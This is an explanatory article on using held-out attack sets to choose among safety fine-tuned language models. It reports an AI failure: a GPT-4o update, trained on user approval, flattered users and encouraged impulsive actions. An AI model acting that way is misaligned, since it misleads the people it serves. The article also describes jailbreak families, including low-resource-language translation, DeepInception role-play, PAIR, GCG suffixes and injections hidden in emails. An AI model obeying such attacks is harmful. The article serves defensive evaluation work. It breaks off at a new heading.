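# Held-out tests for rare failures when choosing among safety fine-tuning configurations

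## What is being chosen, and what it is tested on

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Safety fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training that teaches the model to decline requests for help with serious harm and still answer everything else. Developers can do this in many ways, and the resulting models behave differently, so they must choose which one to release. It is sensible to base that choice on a held-out test, which uses inputs kept out of training.

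Choosing among configurations is hard because the failures that matter most are rare. A competently fine-tuned model seldom helps with something dangerous when a user asks openly, but it may still do so when the request is disguised or repeated many times.

A developer may have 12 fine-tuned versions of one model, each of which refuses nearly every plainly harmful request. The developer needs to find out which version fails least when someone tries to make it fail.

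That starting position is common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts to which a model's answer did not facilitate the harm. On the claude.ai website, four Claude models score between 98.5% and 99.5%. Through the programming interface, without the website's standing instructions, five models score between 94.7% and 97.1%. The ranking also changes, with Fable 5.1 last of the five through the interface but within a hundredth of a percentage point of the top on the website. Although these are separate products rather than rival versions of one, the same lessons apply to the developer's choice. Plain requests leave little room to tell good models apart, and the developer should test the 12 under the instructions they will run with after release.

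### Where the 12 come from

In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects pairs, each an input with the answer the model ought to give, and trains the model to make those answers more probable. For safety, some pairs join a harmful request to a refusal and others join a harmless request to a helpful reply. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests),

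where the loss is a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the desired answer. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may cost usefulness. In a variant of the method, each training refusal follows a few words of apparent agreement, so that the model learns to back out of an answer it has already begun.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input, in which one answer is preferred to the other. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a separate reward model to score answers roughly as people would. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) describes direct preference optimisation as skipping the reward model and directly raising the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the other.

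In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. The version in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the size of that penalty must also be chosen.

Adversarial training can supply training data for any of these methods. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes it as finding inputs on which a model does especially poorly and then training the model on them. This helps the model, but an attack used in training can no longer show how the model handles attacks it wasn't trained on.

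A configuration is a full recipe for safety fine-tuning: the data mix, the training method, the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model) and the stopping point. A candidate is the trained model that one configuration produces. Combining three values of α, the plain and modified forms of supervised fine-tuning, and two stopping points already gives 12 candidates.

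*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) lists typical settings: low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters; a learning rate of 0.0001; one pass through the data; and the random seeds 21, 42 and 84. A seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples, and it can affect how harmful the resulting model is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model after four passes through a general instruction dataset, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. This was ordinary instruction training, so the size of the effect may differ for safety data. Averaging over three seeds is a fair way to compare methods, but a developer releases a single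 model, so each seed produces a separate candidate. Each saved stage of a run is also a candidate, and Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points during training.

The developer probably can't work out the best recipe without testing. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) lists mixing a small fraction of safety demonstrations into the other training data as one of the known ways to preserve safety, but that leaves open how small the fraction should be. According to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding more safety examples does not always make a model safer, and too many teach it to reject harmless queries.

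### What counts as a failure

A rare failure is a serious misbehaviour that happens too rarely in ordinary use for random sampling to count it reliably. An example is a chatbot giving out working instructions for making chlorine gas once in a million queries.

Over-refusal, the opposite fault, is refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Llama-3-8B declined to help build a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. They measured both faults in 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both figures below 1%. A high refusal rate is therefore no evidence of safety. Because a model can look safe just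 by refusing more, the developer should measure over-refusal beside every safety score. A related pass-or-fail check, called a capability gate, rejects any candidate whose general ability has dropped, such as one that can no longer solve the school mathematics it solved before fine-tuning.

A judge decides whether a given output is a failure. It may be a person reading transcripts or a model with a scoring scheme and a cut-off. The choice of judge can affect the results more than anything else. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three models, with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the responses back into English. A keyword judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, ranked this attack first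 of the eight at 96.0%. A model judge, which scored whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was, ranked it last at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which the keyword judge had counted as success. In general, though, Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between judges does not establish which one is wrong, and that finding out requires someone to label individual responses independently.

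### Attacks, and how to count their successes

An attack is an input designed to elicit misbehaviour that the plain request would not, such as a request in Zulu for the forbidden instructions. Attacks that share a technique form an attack family. Translation is one family. Role-play is another, and it includes DeepInception, an attack from the same experiments that wraps the request in layers of science fiction with more than five characters.

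An adaptive attack searches for weaknesses in the particular candidate under test, whereas a fixed list gives all 12 candidates the same prompts. In PAIR, another of the eight, a second model revises the prompt based on the target's responses.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the misbehaviour, under a stated number of tries. Suppose 30 of 100 disguised requests yield harmful instructions when each may be sent five times: the rate is 30% at five tries. Without the last two words the figure means little. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) documents that the phrase "attack success rate" covers different quantities across studies, and even within a single study. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common version, which counts a request as a success if any of up to K responses passes the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability p,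 the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, while at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time, even though the attack is the same. Changing the test settings can also reverse rankings. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led DeepInception by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed by 50 points when the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request. They also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the response limit alone. Comparing the 12 candidates fairly therefore requires using the same attacks, number of tries and judge for each.

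### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An in-distribution test uses inputs drawn at random from ordinary use or from the training source. Suppose a model fails on one in a million such inputs. A test of a million inputs, or a day of use at a million queries, would then produce 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one failure on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) includes this calculation in a footnote, but its formula equates the average with the chance of at least one failure on a given day. That chance is about 63%, because some days have no failures and others have two or three. At a billion queries a day, the same model fails about a thousand times.

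If that model is tested on 1,000 random queries, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 0.1%. A candidate ten times worse would show a failure about 1% of the time, so the two would almost always tie at zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

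A failure can be rare because few queries cause it or because the model seldom produces it on any given query, and the two cases call for different tests. In the first case, a few odd queries produce a harmful answer every time, while nearly all others are safe. In the second, the model's answers to the same query vary because it picks each next word partly at random, and only an occasional answer is harmful. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that one sampled output to it shows the behaviour in question. An overall rate of one in a million could mean that one query in a million has an elicitation probability of 1, or that every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. If a single query causes all the failures, taking more samples per query won't reveal them unless that query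 is already in the test. If every query has the same small elicitation probability, testing a wider variety of queries works no better than sampling one query repeatedly.

Many evaluations take only one answer per query, so they can easily miss rare outputs. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-tuned models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They first took a single "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. The researchers then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, so the two models that had tied on one answer ended ten points apart.

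Judge errors could account for some of this. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests when each request is sampled 10,000 times, even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs much less often than that, unless its mistakes depend heavily on which model wrote the answer. Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues go on to estimate such small probabilities from far fewer answers.

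### Three roles for data

The developer needs three sets of data: training data to train the candidates, a validation set of held-out tests to choose among them, and a final test set of separate held-out tests to evaluate the chosen candidate. The developer runs the final test set only once, and its results don't influence any choice.

Ziegler and colleagues divided their data this way when they trained a classifier to keep injuries out of machine-written stories. They used 1,492 handwritten attack examples for training and 253 for validation, and split two more batches of attacks similarly. They tested on 100,033 ordinary examples and a separate collection of 1,584 attack examples that they had not used for training or validation.

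Training, selection and final testing each need a separate set of attacks. If the developer trains a model on an attack and then tests with it, a refusal may show only that the model learned that attack, not that it would refuse others. Reusing the validation set as the final test causes a less obvious error. Suppose all 12 candidates are equally good, each failing on 5% of attacks, and the developer tries 200 attacks on each, so that the expected count is 10 failures per candidate. If the results are independent, the candidate with the fewest failures will usually show about 5 by luck alone, and the developer will report a failure rate of 2.5% for a model whose real rate is 5%. This gap between the winner's validation score and its true performance is called selection bias, and it comes from picking the best of several noisy scores. Testing the winner on new attacks removes the bias, because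 its luck on the validation set doesn't carry over to them.

Whether data serves as training or validation data depends on how the developer uses the results. For example, a detector is any test that flags a model as probably misaligned, such as by catching it in a lie about what it has done. A developer uses the detector for validation when discarding flagged candidates, but for training when training the model until the flag disappears.

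The developer with 12 candidates first stops using average error on random inputs to rank them, even though it is the most convenient measure. The developer then builds the attack set and divides it between validation and the final test, estimates each candidate's failure rate on the validation attacks and the uncertainty of that estimate, and chooses one candidate, taking over-refusal and the capability gate into account. Each further look at the validation results to adjust something makes that set slightly less reliable, so the developer has to limit such looks or account for them. The developer runs the final test after all these steps.

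## Why average error cannot rank the candidates

Average error is the share of in-distribution inputs on which a candidate does the wrong thing. Most developers already measure it, and it will expose a candidate whose training went badly wrong. But if 12 candidates all behave well in ordinary use, it gives almost no information about which one fails least. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models both on 100,033 random inputs and with deliberate attacks, and only the attacks could distinguish between the models.

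### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues built a system to continue stories without injuring anyone in them. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and had the language model generate another. Injuries included illness, death and any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The failure that mattered was the classifier accepting a sentence that introduced an injury.

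The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. The researchers then trained three more classifiers, adding one kind of attack each time:

- For the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand that an existing classifier scored as safe.
- For the next, GPT-3, a language model of the time, paraphrased the handwritten attacks.
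- For the last, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and offered replacements, ordered by how far each would lower it.

The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for every attack example they added. All four classifiers trained on the same number of examples, so the amount of data can't explain any difference between them. Each classifier was the best of 25 models trained using five learning rates and five random seeds.

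A classifier can avoid every injury by rejecting every sentence, so the researchers set the thresholds by story quality. They asked contractors to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a 50% win rate means equal quality, and chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%. The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the system discarded a sentence if the classifier gave it even about a 1-in-500 chance of being injurious. This strict filtering barely reduced quality. In a check on 5,000 prompts, the filtered sentences won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons.

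Human labellers marked 2,447 of the 100,033 random snippets as injurious. The four classifiers did almost equally well on them:

| Classifier | Attacks in its training data | Injurious snippets missed, of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 2 | 25.5% |
| + manual | Handwritten | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | Handwritten, paraphrased | 2 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted | Handwritten, paraphrased, tool-assisted | 2 | 24.5% |

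Ranking by misses would put the second classifier last because of a single snippet, and even that difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Some classifiers missed the same snippets, so the nine misses involve only four different ones, and the researchers considered only one of those clearly injurious. In another, a character tells Logan that he didn't look so good last time, which probably means he was hurt or ill but could mean he was drunk. If only the clear case counts, the misses become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the fourth classifier ranks first. The labellers also disagreed on 391 of the random snippets, so a slightly different reading of the rules could easily reorder the four classifiers.

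The researchers also estimated how often the whole system would print a sentence describing an injury if it kept drawing sentences until one passed. The estimates were 3.0 per 100,000 for the baseline and 2.2 for the final classifier. All four 95% confidence intervals started at zero and reached at least 5.6 per 100,000, and the researchers thought these intervals were probably too narrow.

The attacks distinguished the classifiers much more clearly. Contractors using the rewriting tool needed an average of 13 minutes (confidence interval 12 to 14) to get an injurious snippet past the baseline and 26 minutes (24 to 29) to get one past the final classifier. Without the tool, they needed an average of 20 minutes for the baseline and 44 for the final classifier. In the main attack experiment, each contractor was randomly assigned a classifier each day and wasn't told which it was. The time per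 successful attack rose with each successive classifier.

The researchers then ran every classifier on the attacks found against the other three. Later classifiers generally missed fewer of these attacks. The final classifier resisted attacks found against the earlier ones, but attacks found against it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Its remaining weaknesses were therefore mostly old ones that training had failed to remove. Each classifier fails on every attack found against itself, because the tool accepted a snippet only once that classifier had passed it. A pool of attacks should therefore draw equally on every candidate, so that none looks worse because more of the attacks were found against it.

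The final classifier was still unsafe, and a contractor could break it in under half an hour. The contractors' successes tended to be borderline cases, whereas one researcher, after about an hour with the tool, got a sentence past the classifier that began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". But the developer has to choose the best candidate, and for that the attack times were far more useful than 100,033 random snippets.

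### How many samples it takes to tell two candidates apart

The difference between the two tests comes down to a short calculation. Suppose two candidates have true failure rates p1 and p2, and the developer tests each on n independent inputs. A candidate's observed failure rate varies by chance from one test to the next, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

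SE = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n).

By the usual convention, the developer declares a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good candidates would then produce a false alarm in 5% of tests. The developer also wants a good chance, say 80%, of noticing a difference that is real. For that, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, because a normally distributed quantity lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting p1 − p2 equal to 2.80 × SE, squaring both sides and solving for n gives

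n ≈ 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

If two candidates fail on 0.01% and 0.02% of random inputs, the second fails twice as often, a difference that matters to a developer. The bracketed term in the formula is 0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998, or about 0.0003, and the squared difference is 0.00000001. The formula gives about 235,000 samples for each candidate. For 12 candidates, a judge would have to assess 2.8 million outputs.

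Now suppose the same two candidates fail on 10% and 20% of attacks. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, the squared difference is 0.01, and n is 196. Testing each candidate on about 200 attacks therefore distinguishes them as well as testing each on 235,000 random inputs, roughly 1,200 times as many.

The two tests need similar numbers of failures to detect a twofold difference between candidates. The random test would produce about 24 failures for the better candidate and 47 for the worse one, and the attack test about 20 and 39. The attack test needs far fewer queries to produce them.

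Redwood's random test was far too small to separate the two classifiers. If their true miss rates were exactly the observed 2 and 3 out of 2,447, separating them would take about 96,000 injurious snippets per classifier. Only 2.4% of random snippets were injurious, so Redwood would have had to label nearly 4 million snippets to find that many.

The formula assumes a separate random sample for each candidate. Running both candidates on the same inputs, as Redwood did, reduces the number of inputs needed, by at most two-thirds in the 0.01% and 0.02% example. The formula also assumes independent inputs, which are easier to get with random queries than with attacks, because 200 light rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent test than to 200.

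### When the ranking under attack misleads

The 1,200-fold saving depends on the assumption that the candidate that fails least under attack also fails least in real use. If that is false, even a very precise measurement of failures under attack will lead the developer to choose the wrong candidate.

Redwood's experiment can't confirm the assumption. The estimated failure rate on ordinary stories fell from the baseline to the final classifier, in line with the attack times, but the uncertainty was so large that the true rate could have risen instead. Developers will usually face this difficulty, because if they could measure rare failures in ordinary use well enough to check the ranking, they would have little need for the attacks.

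One way for the assumption to fail is simple arithmetic. A candidate's failure rate in use is a mixture:

(share of queries that are attacks) × (failure rate on attacks) + (share that are ordinary) × (failure rate on ordinary queries).

Suppose that one query in 10,000 is an attack. Candidate A fails on 10% of attacks and 1 in 50,000 ordinary queries. Candidate B fails on 20% of attacks but only 1 in a million ordinary queries. Per million queries, A fails about 30 times, 10 of them under attack, and B fails about 21 times, 20 of them under attack. B is safer overall, even though attacks on it succeed twice as often. If A's ordinary failure rate were also 1 in a million, A would fail only about 11 times per million queries and be the safer choice. The ranking under attack is therefore most trustworthy when attackers cause most of the serious failures. That seems likely for a chatbot that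 refuses to help make weapons, but less likely for one that occasionally gives a confused user dangerous medical advice.

The assumption also fails when a candidate has trained on the kind of attack used to test it. Redwood's final classifier was trained on 4,904 tool-assisted rewrites, and the contractors who attacked it used the same tool. It may partly have learned to recognise the odd style of rewritten snippets, which would help very little with ordinary stories. That can't fully explain why it took longer to break than the baseline, because the two middle classifiers also took longer and had never trained on tool-assisted rewrites.

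The ranking can also depend on who attacks the models. Redwood's contractors and researchers had the same tool but found different kinds of failure because they searched in different ways. If the people attacking the released model search differently from the testers, or keep trying for longer, they may find a different candidate easiest to break. More tries per request can be enough to change safety rankings.

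### The choice of metric changes which model wins

An attack test deliberately gives rare, difficult inputs more weight than they have in ordinary use. Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same choice of weighting years earlier, and their results show how much it can matter.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained models to recognise whether a person in a photograph had blond or dark hair. Few of the blond people in the training photographs were men, so a model could do well by using signs of gender to predict hair colour, but it would then misclassify blond men. The researchers split the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and measured each model's average accuracy and its accuracy on its worst group.

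They compared two training objectives. The usual one minimises the average loss over all examples. The other, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss within g).

They trained models on each objective in three ways: with standard settings, with a strong penalty on large parameter values, and with training stopped after one pass through the data. These were the results on test photographs:

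| Training objective | Settings | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group loss | Standard | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average loss | Strong penalty | **95.8%** | 37.8% |
| Worst-group loss | Strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Average loss | Stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group loss | Stopped early | 91.8% | **88.3%** |

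Someone choosing by average accuracy would take the third model, which gets most of its worst group wrong. The last model has the best worst-group accuracy but the lowest average of the six. The model with the best worst-group accuracy also had the lowest average in the researchers' other two tasks, which involved bird photographs and pairs of sentences.

Average accuracy can miss such a large problem because it weights each group by its size. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or 0.85%. If they are equally rare in the test, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses less than a percentage point of average accuracy. Small differences on the other 99% can outweigh that loss. Disguised requests for dangerous instructions are presumably a far smaller share of a chatbot's traffic.

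The first two rows show that training for the worst group made no difference under standard settings. Both models had learned the training photographs almost perfectly, so almost no loss was left to reduce in any group. The gap between groups appeared only on new photographs. A developer therefore has to test on held-out data whether a recipe designed to prevent rare failures has worked.

Later researchers have largely continued to choose models by worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses it to select the checkpoint for every training method it compares, including some that never use group labels in training. When group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a cruder substitute, accuracy on the worst class (such as all blond people), which needs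 only the ordinary labels.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) provides the best recent counterexample. On Waterbirds, the bird-photograph task that Sagawa and colleagues made, its method reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy with group labels. A version that used no group labels and chose its settings by mean validation accuracy still reached 89.3%. The paper notes that the validation data must be representative of the test data. Waterbirds meets this condition because Sagawa and colleagues built both sets so that each type of bird appears equally often against land and water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so an average over the validation set gives the difficult cases far more weight than they had in training. In that respect it resembles an average over a set of attacks more than an average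 over random queries, so the result supports choosing validation inputs carefully but is little evidence for choosing them at random.

Worst-group selection is noisy when the group has few examples. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as lopsided as the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case, a validation set with only two examples from the minority groups, where a long search over settings may turn up a model that gets both right by luck. If 12 useless candidates each have a 50% chance on each of two examples, and their guesses are independent, the probability that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75^12, or about 97%. Average error can hide rare failures, but switching to error on the worst attack family makes the choice largely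 random if that family has only two attacks.

### When to stop training

The best point to stop training also depends on whether the classifier must resist attacks. Developers commonly train ordinary classifiers for as long as they can, because error on new data tends to keep falling or at least not to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long does harm when the aim is to resist attacks.

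The experiments used adversarial training for images. At each step, an attack algorithm alters the pixels to make the model as wrong as possible, changing each by at most 8 parts in 255 in the main experiment, and the model trains on the altered images. The robust error is the share of test images that the model gets wrong under such an attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, robust error fell to 43.2% partway through training and then climbed to 51.4% by the end. Meanwhile the model kept improving on attacked versions of its training images, so the decline was not visible in the training figures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, continuing to train an existing model raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

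The 43.2% figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose the stopping point. They therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller model, this time setting aside 1,000 training images to make that choice. They attacked these images throughout training and kept the saved version of the model with the lowest error on them. That version had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best version from the whole run, so a modest held-out set of attacked images was enough to recover almost all of the lost performance.

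Choosing the stopping point well also reduced robust error as much as a better algorithm did. Researchers had regarded TRADES, a newer training method with a robust error of 43.4%, as a substantial advance over the older one. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% with the older method, on the same network and against the same attack, just by picking the best stage of training. When they let TRADES train to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

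*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still finds the effect on CIFAR-10, and finds it worse when the attacker may change the pixels more. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lists remedies tried since 2020, such as reweighting the examples and perturbing the model's parameters during training. Early stopping also remains in use. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks the validation images after every pass through the data to decide when to stop, then evaluates the finished models with two stronger attacks.

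These findings concern image classifiers and tiny changes to pixels. A language model's resistance to role-play attacks may not decline in the same way, or at all. Still, saving several checkpoints from a run takes few resources, and testing them under attack is the only way to find out whether the last one is the best.

### A release guided by approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which millions of people used through ChatGPT, on the basis of aggregate approval. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

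OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch the update. The company's standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new model and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good results. It launched the update based on the users' response and later called that "the wrong call".

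Unlike Redwood's problem, this one didn't come from a shortage of samples, since the sycophancy was common enough for the company to notice within days. The A/B test measured approval, which was the wrong quantity because people often like being agreed with, and a larger test would only have measured it more precisely. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kinds of ratings the A/B test used to judge the result. A model that had learned to please users at some cost to honesty would likely do well on such a test.

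OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The developer with 12 candidates can apply this by first listing the serious failures and then making sure that at least one test targets each, because a high average on the other tests can't make up for a missing one.

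### What average error is good for

Average error still has advantages. It is easy to measure, because the developer needs only a sample of ordinary inputs and no one has to invent attacks. It is also stable, because every input contributes to it. Redwood's comparison of story quality on 5,000 prompts, for example, had a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points. Finally, average error reflects what most users will experience, whereas an attack success rate depends on who attacked and how hard they tried.

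Those are good reasons to keep it as a constraint, like the capability gate, and to rank the candidates that pass by how well they hold up under attack. Redwood used its quality floor in much the same way. The researchers required each of the four classifiers to leave the stories almost as good as before, and then compared how hard the classifiers were to break.

Requiring a minimum average accuracy can change which hair-colour model is chosen. With no minimum, the best model under the worst-group rule has 88.3% worst-group accuracy and 91.8% average accuracy. If the developer requires an average of at least 93%, the best remaining model has 86.7% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy falls by 1.6 points and average accuracy rises by 1.7, which many developers would accept. Raising the minimum to 94% would leave only models with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%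 or less. The developer should therefore use the validation data to check how much each possible minimum would reduce worst-group accuracy before fixing one.

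## How to build a held-out set of attacks

To rank the 12 candidates by how well they resist attack, the developer needs attacks that aren't in any candidate's training data. Holding out a random tenth of the attack prompts isn't enough, because the rest may include near-duplicates.

Suppose the training data include a role-play in which a chemist tells an apprentice how to make chlorine gas. The developer could test the candidates with a reworded version of the scene, which holds out only a prompt. Using the same scene to ask about a different crime holds out a topic, and asking about chlorine in Zulu holds out an attack family. Spreading the request over five messages holds out an interaction format. The developer could also let strangers attack the candidates however they like, which holds out the attackers. Each of these tests usually resembles the training data less than the one before,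 so passing it is stronger evidence that a candidate will resist new attacks.

### From new prompts to new attackers

Holding out single prompts tests only whether a candidate still refuses after small changes in wording. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such a test can overstate performance on a related task, detecting malicious prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With a random split, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. When Fomin instead held out each whole dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

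Prompts from one source tend to look alike. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source often revealed which kind of prompt it was. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which was also large on datasets that mixed the two kinds. Fomin tried seven standard changes to the training, and none closed the gap. Its size may differ for chat models, which learn to answer requests rather than classify them, but splitting by source is an easy precaution. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) splits one collection of jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to drop its refusals) both ways, once at random and once with four sources for training and five others for testing.

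The best-known split by topic is in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which divides 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes, into a validation set of 100 and a test set of 410. Users of the benchmark may not tune attacks or defences on the test behaviours or on any behaviour with the same meaning, since paraphrases would otherwise leak across the split. Passing the test shows that a model's refusals extend to requests it wasn't tuned on, but not that they extend to new attack techniques, because the same attack methods apply to both sets. The behaviours have also been public for more than two years, so a developer who uses them now has to check that none has reached the candidates' training data.

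A set of attacks can contain far fewer topics than prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published collection whose prompts all made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end, so any split puts that request in both sets. The researchers rebuilt the collection with 850 different requests and removed overlaps between their calibration and evaluation sets. All 850 use the same attack template, so the rebuilt collection varies the topic but not the technique.

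The requests must also actually be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the paper reports that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was no violation in two. If the judge counts an answer to a harmless prompt as a failure, the test favours candidates that over-refuse.

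Holding out whole attack families can change which model scores best. Mazeika and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. Afterwards, GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. But averaged over a larger set of attacks, both Llama models resisted better than Zephyr, because the training had helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which rewrites the prompt. A developer who tested only with GCG would have chosen Zephyr, the weakest of the three on average.

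Training and held-out families share techniques when the developer draws the boundaries between families in the wrong place. *Beyond AUROC* tests detectors on 12 families, three of which are persuasive paraphrases that differ in which model wrote them. That split is sensible for testing a detector, but a developer who trained on one of the three and validated on another would be testing a technique the candidates had already been trained on. Attacks that combine techniques can also overlap across families. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, so a developer who wants to hold out role-play has to remove every prompt with a persona, whatever its label.

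A new interaction format can expose failures that no single message would. Fomin also tested LlamaGuard, a filter that Meta built for conversations. It caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 27.4% of attacks hidden in material that a model was asked to process, such as an email. A filter isn't a fine-tuned chat model, but this result is a good reason to test tool use separately if the released model will use tools. A test in a new format can still leak if the developer makes a five-message conversation by cutting up an old one-message prompt, because the candidate's training data may include the pieces. It is better to have someone write the conversation from scratch.

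The strongest test uses attacks from people and models that wrote none of the training attacks, because each attacker has habits that carry over from one prompt to the next. Leaks usually occur when the same model generates both the training and held-out attacks. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained a model to write attacks and kept some adversarial goals out of its training. They also used different tools to detect success on those goals. However, they used the same large model, Qwen3-235B, to suggest examples and disguises for both the training and held-out goals. This suited their purpose of testing whether the attacking model could handle new goals. But if a developer used Qwen to produce both safety data and validation attacks, a candidate could do well by recognising Qwen's style. Human teams cause a similar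 leak when they share successful prompts or start from the same published jailbreaks.

### Splitting prompts that share ingredients

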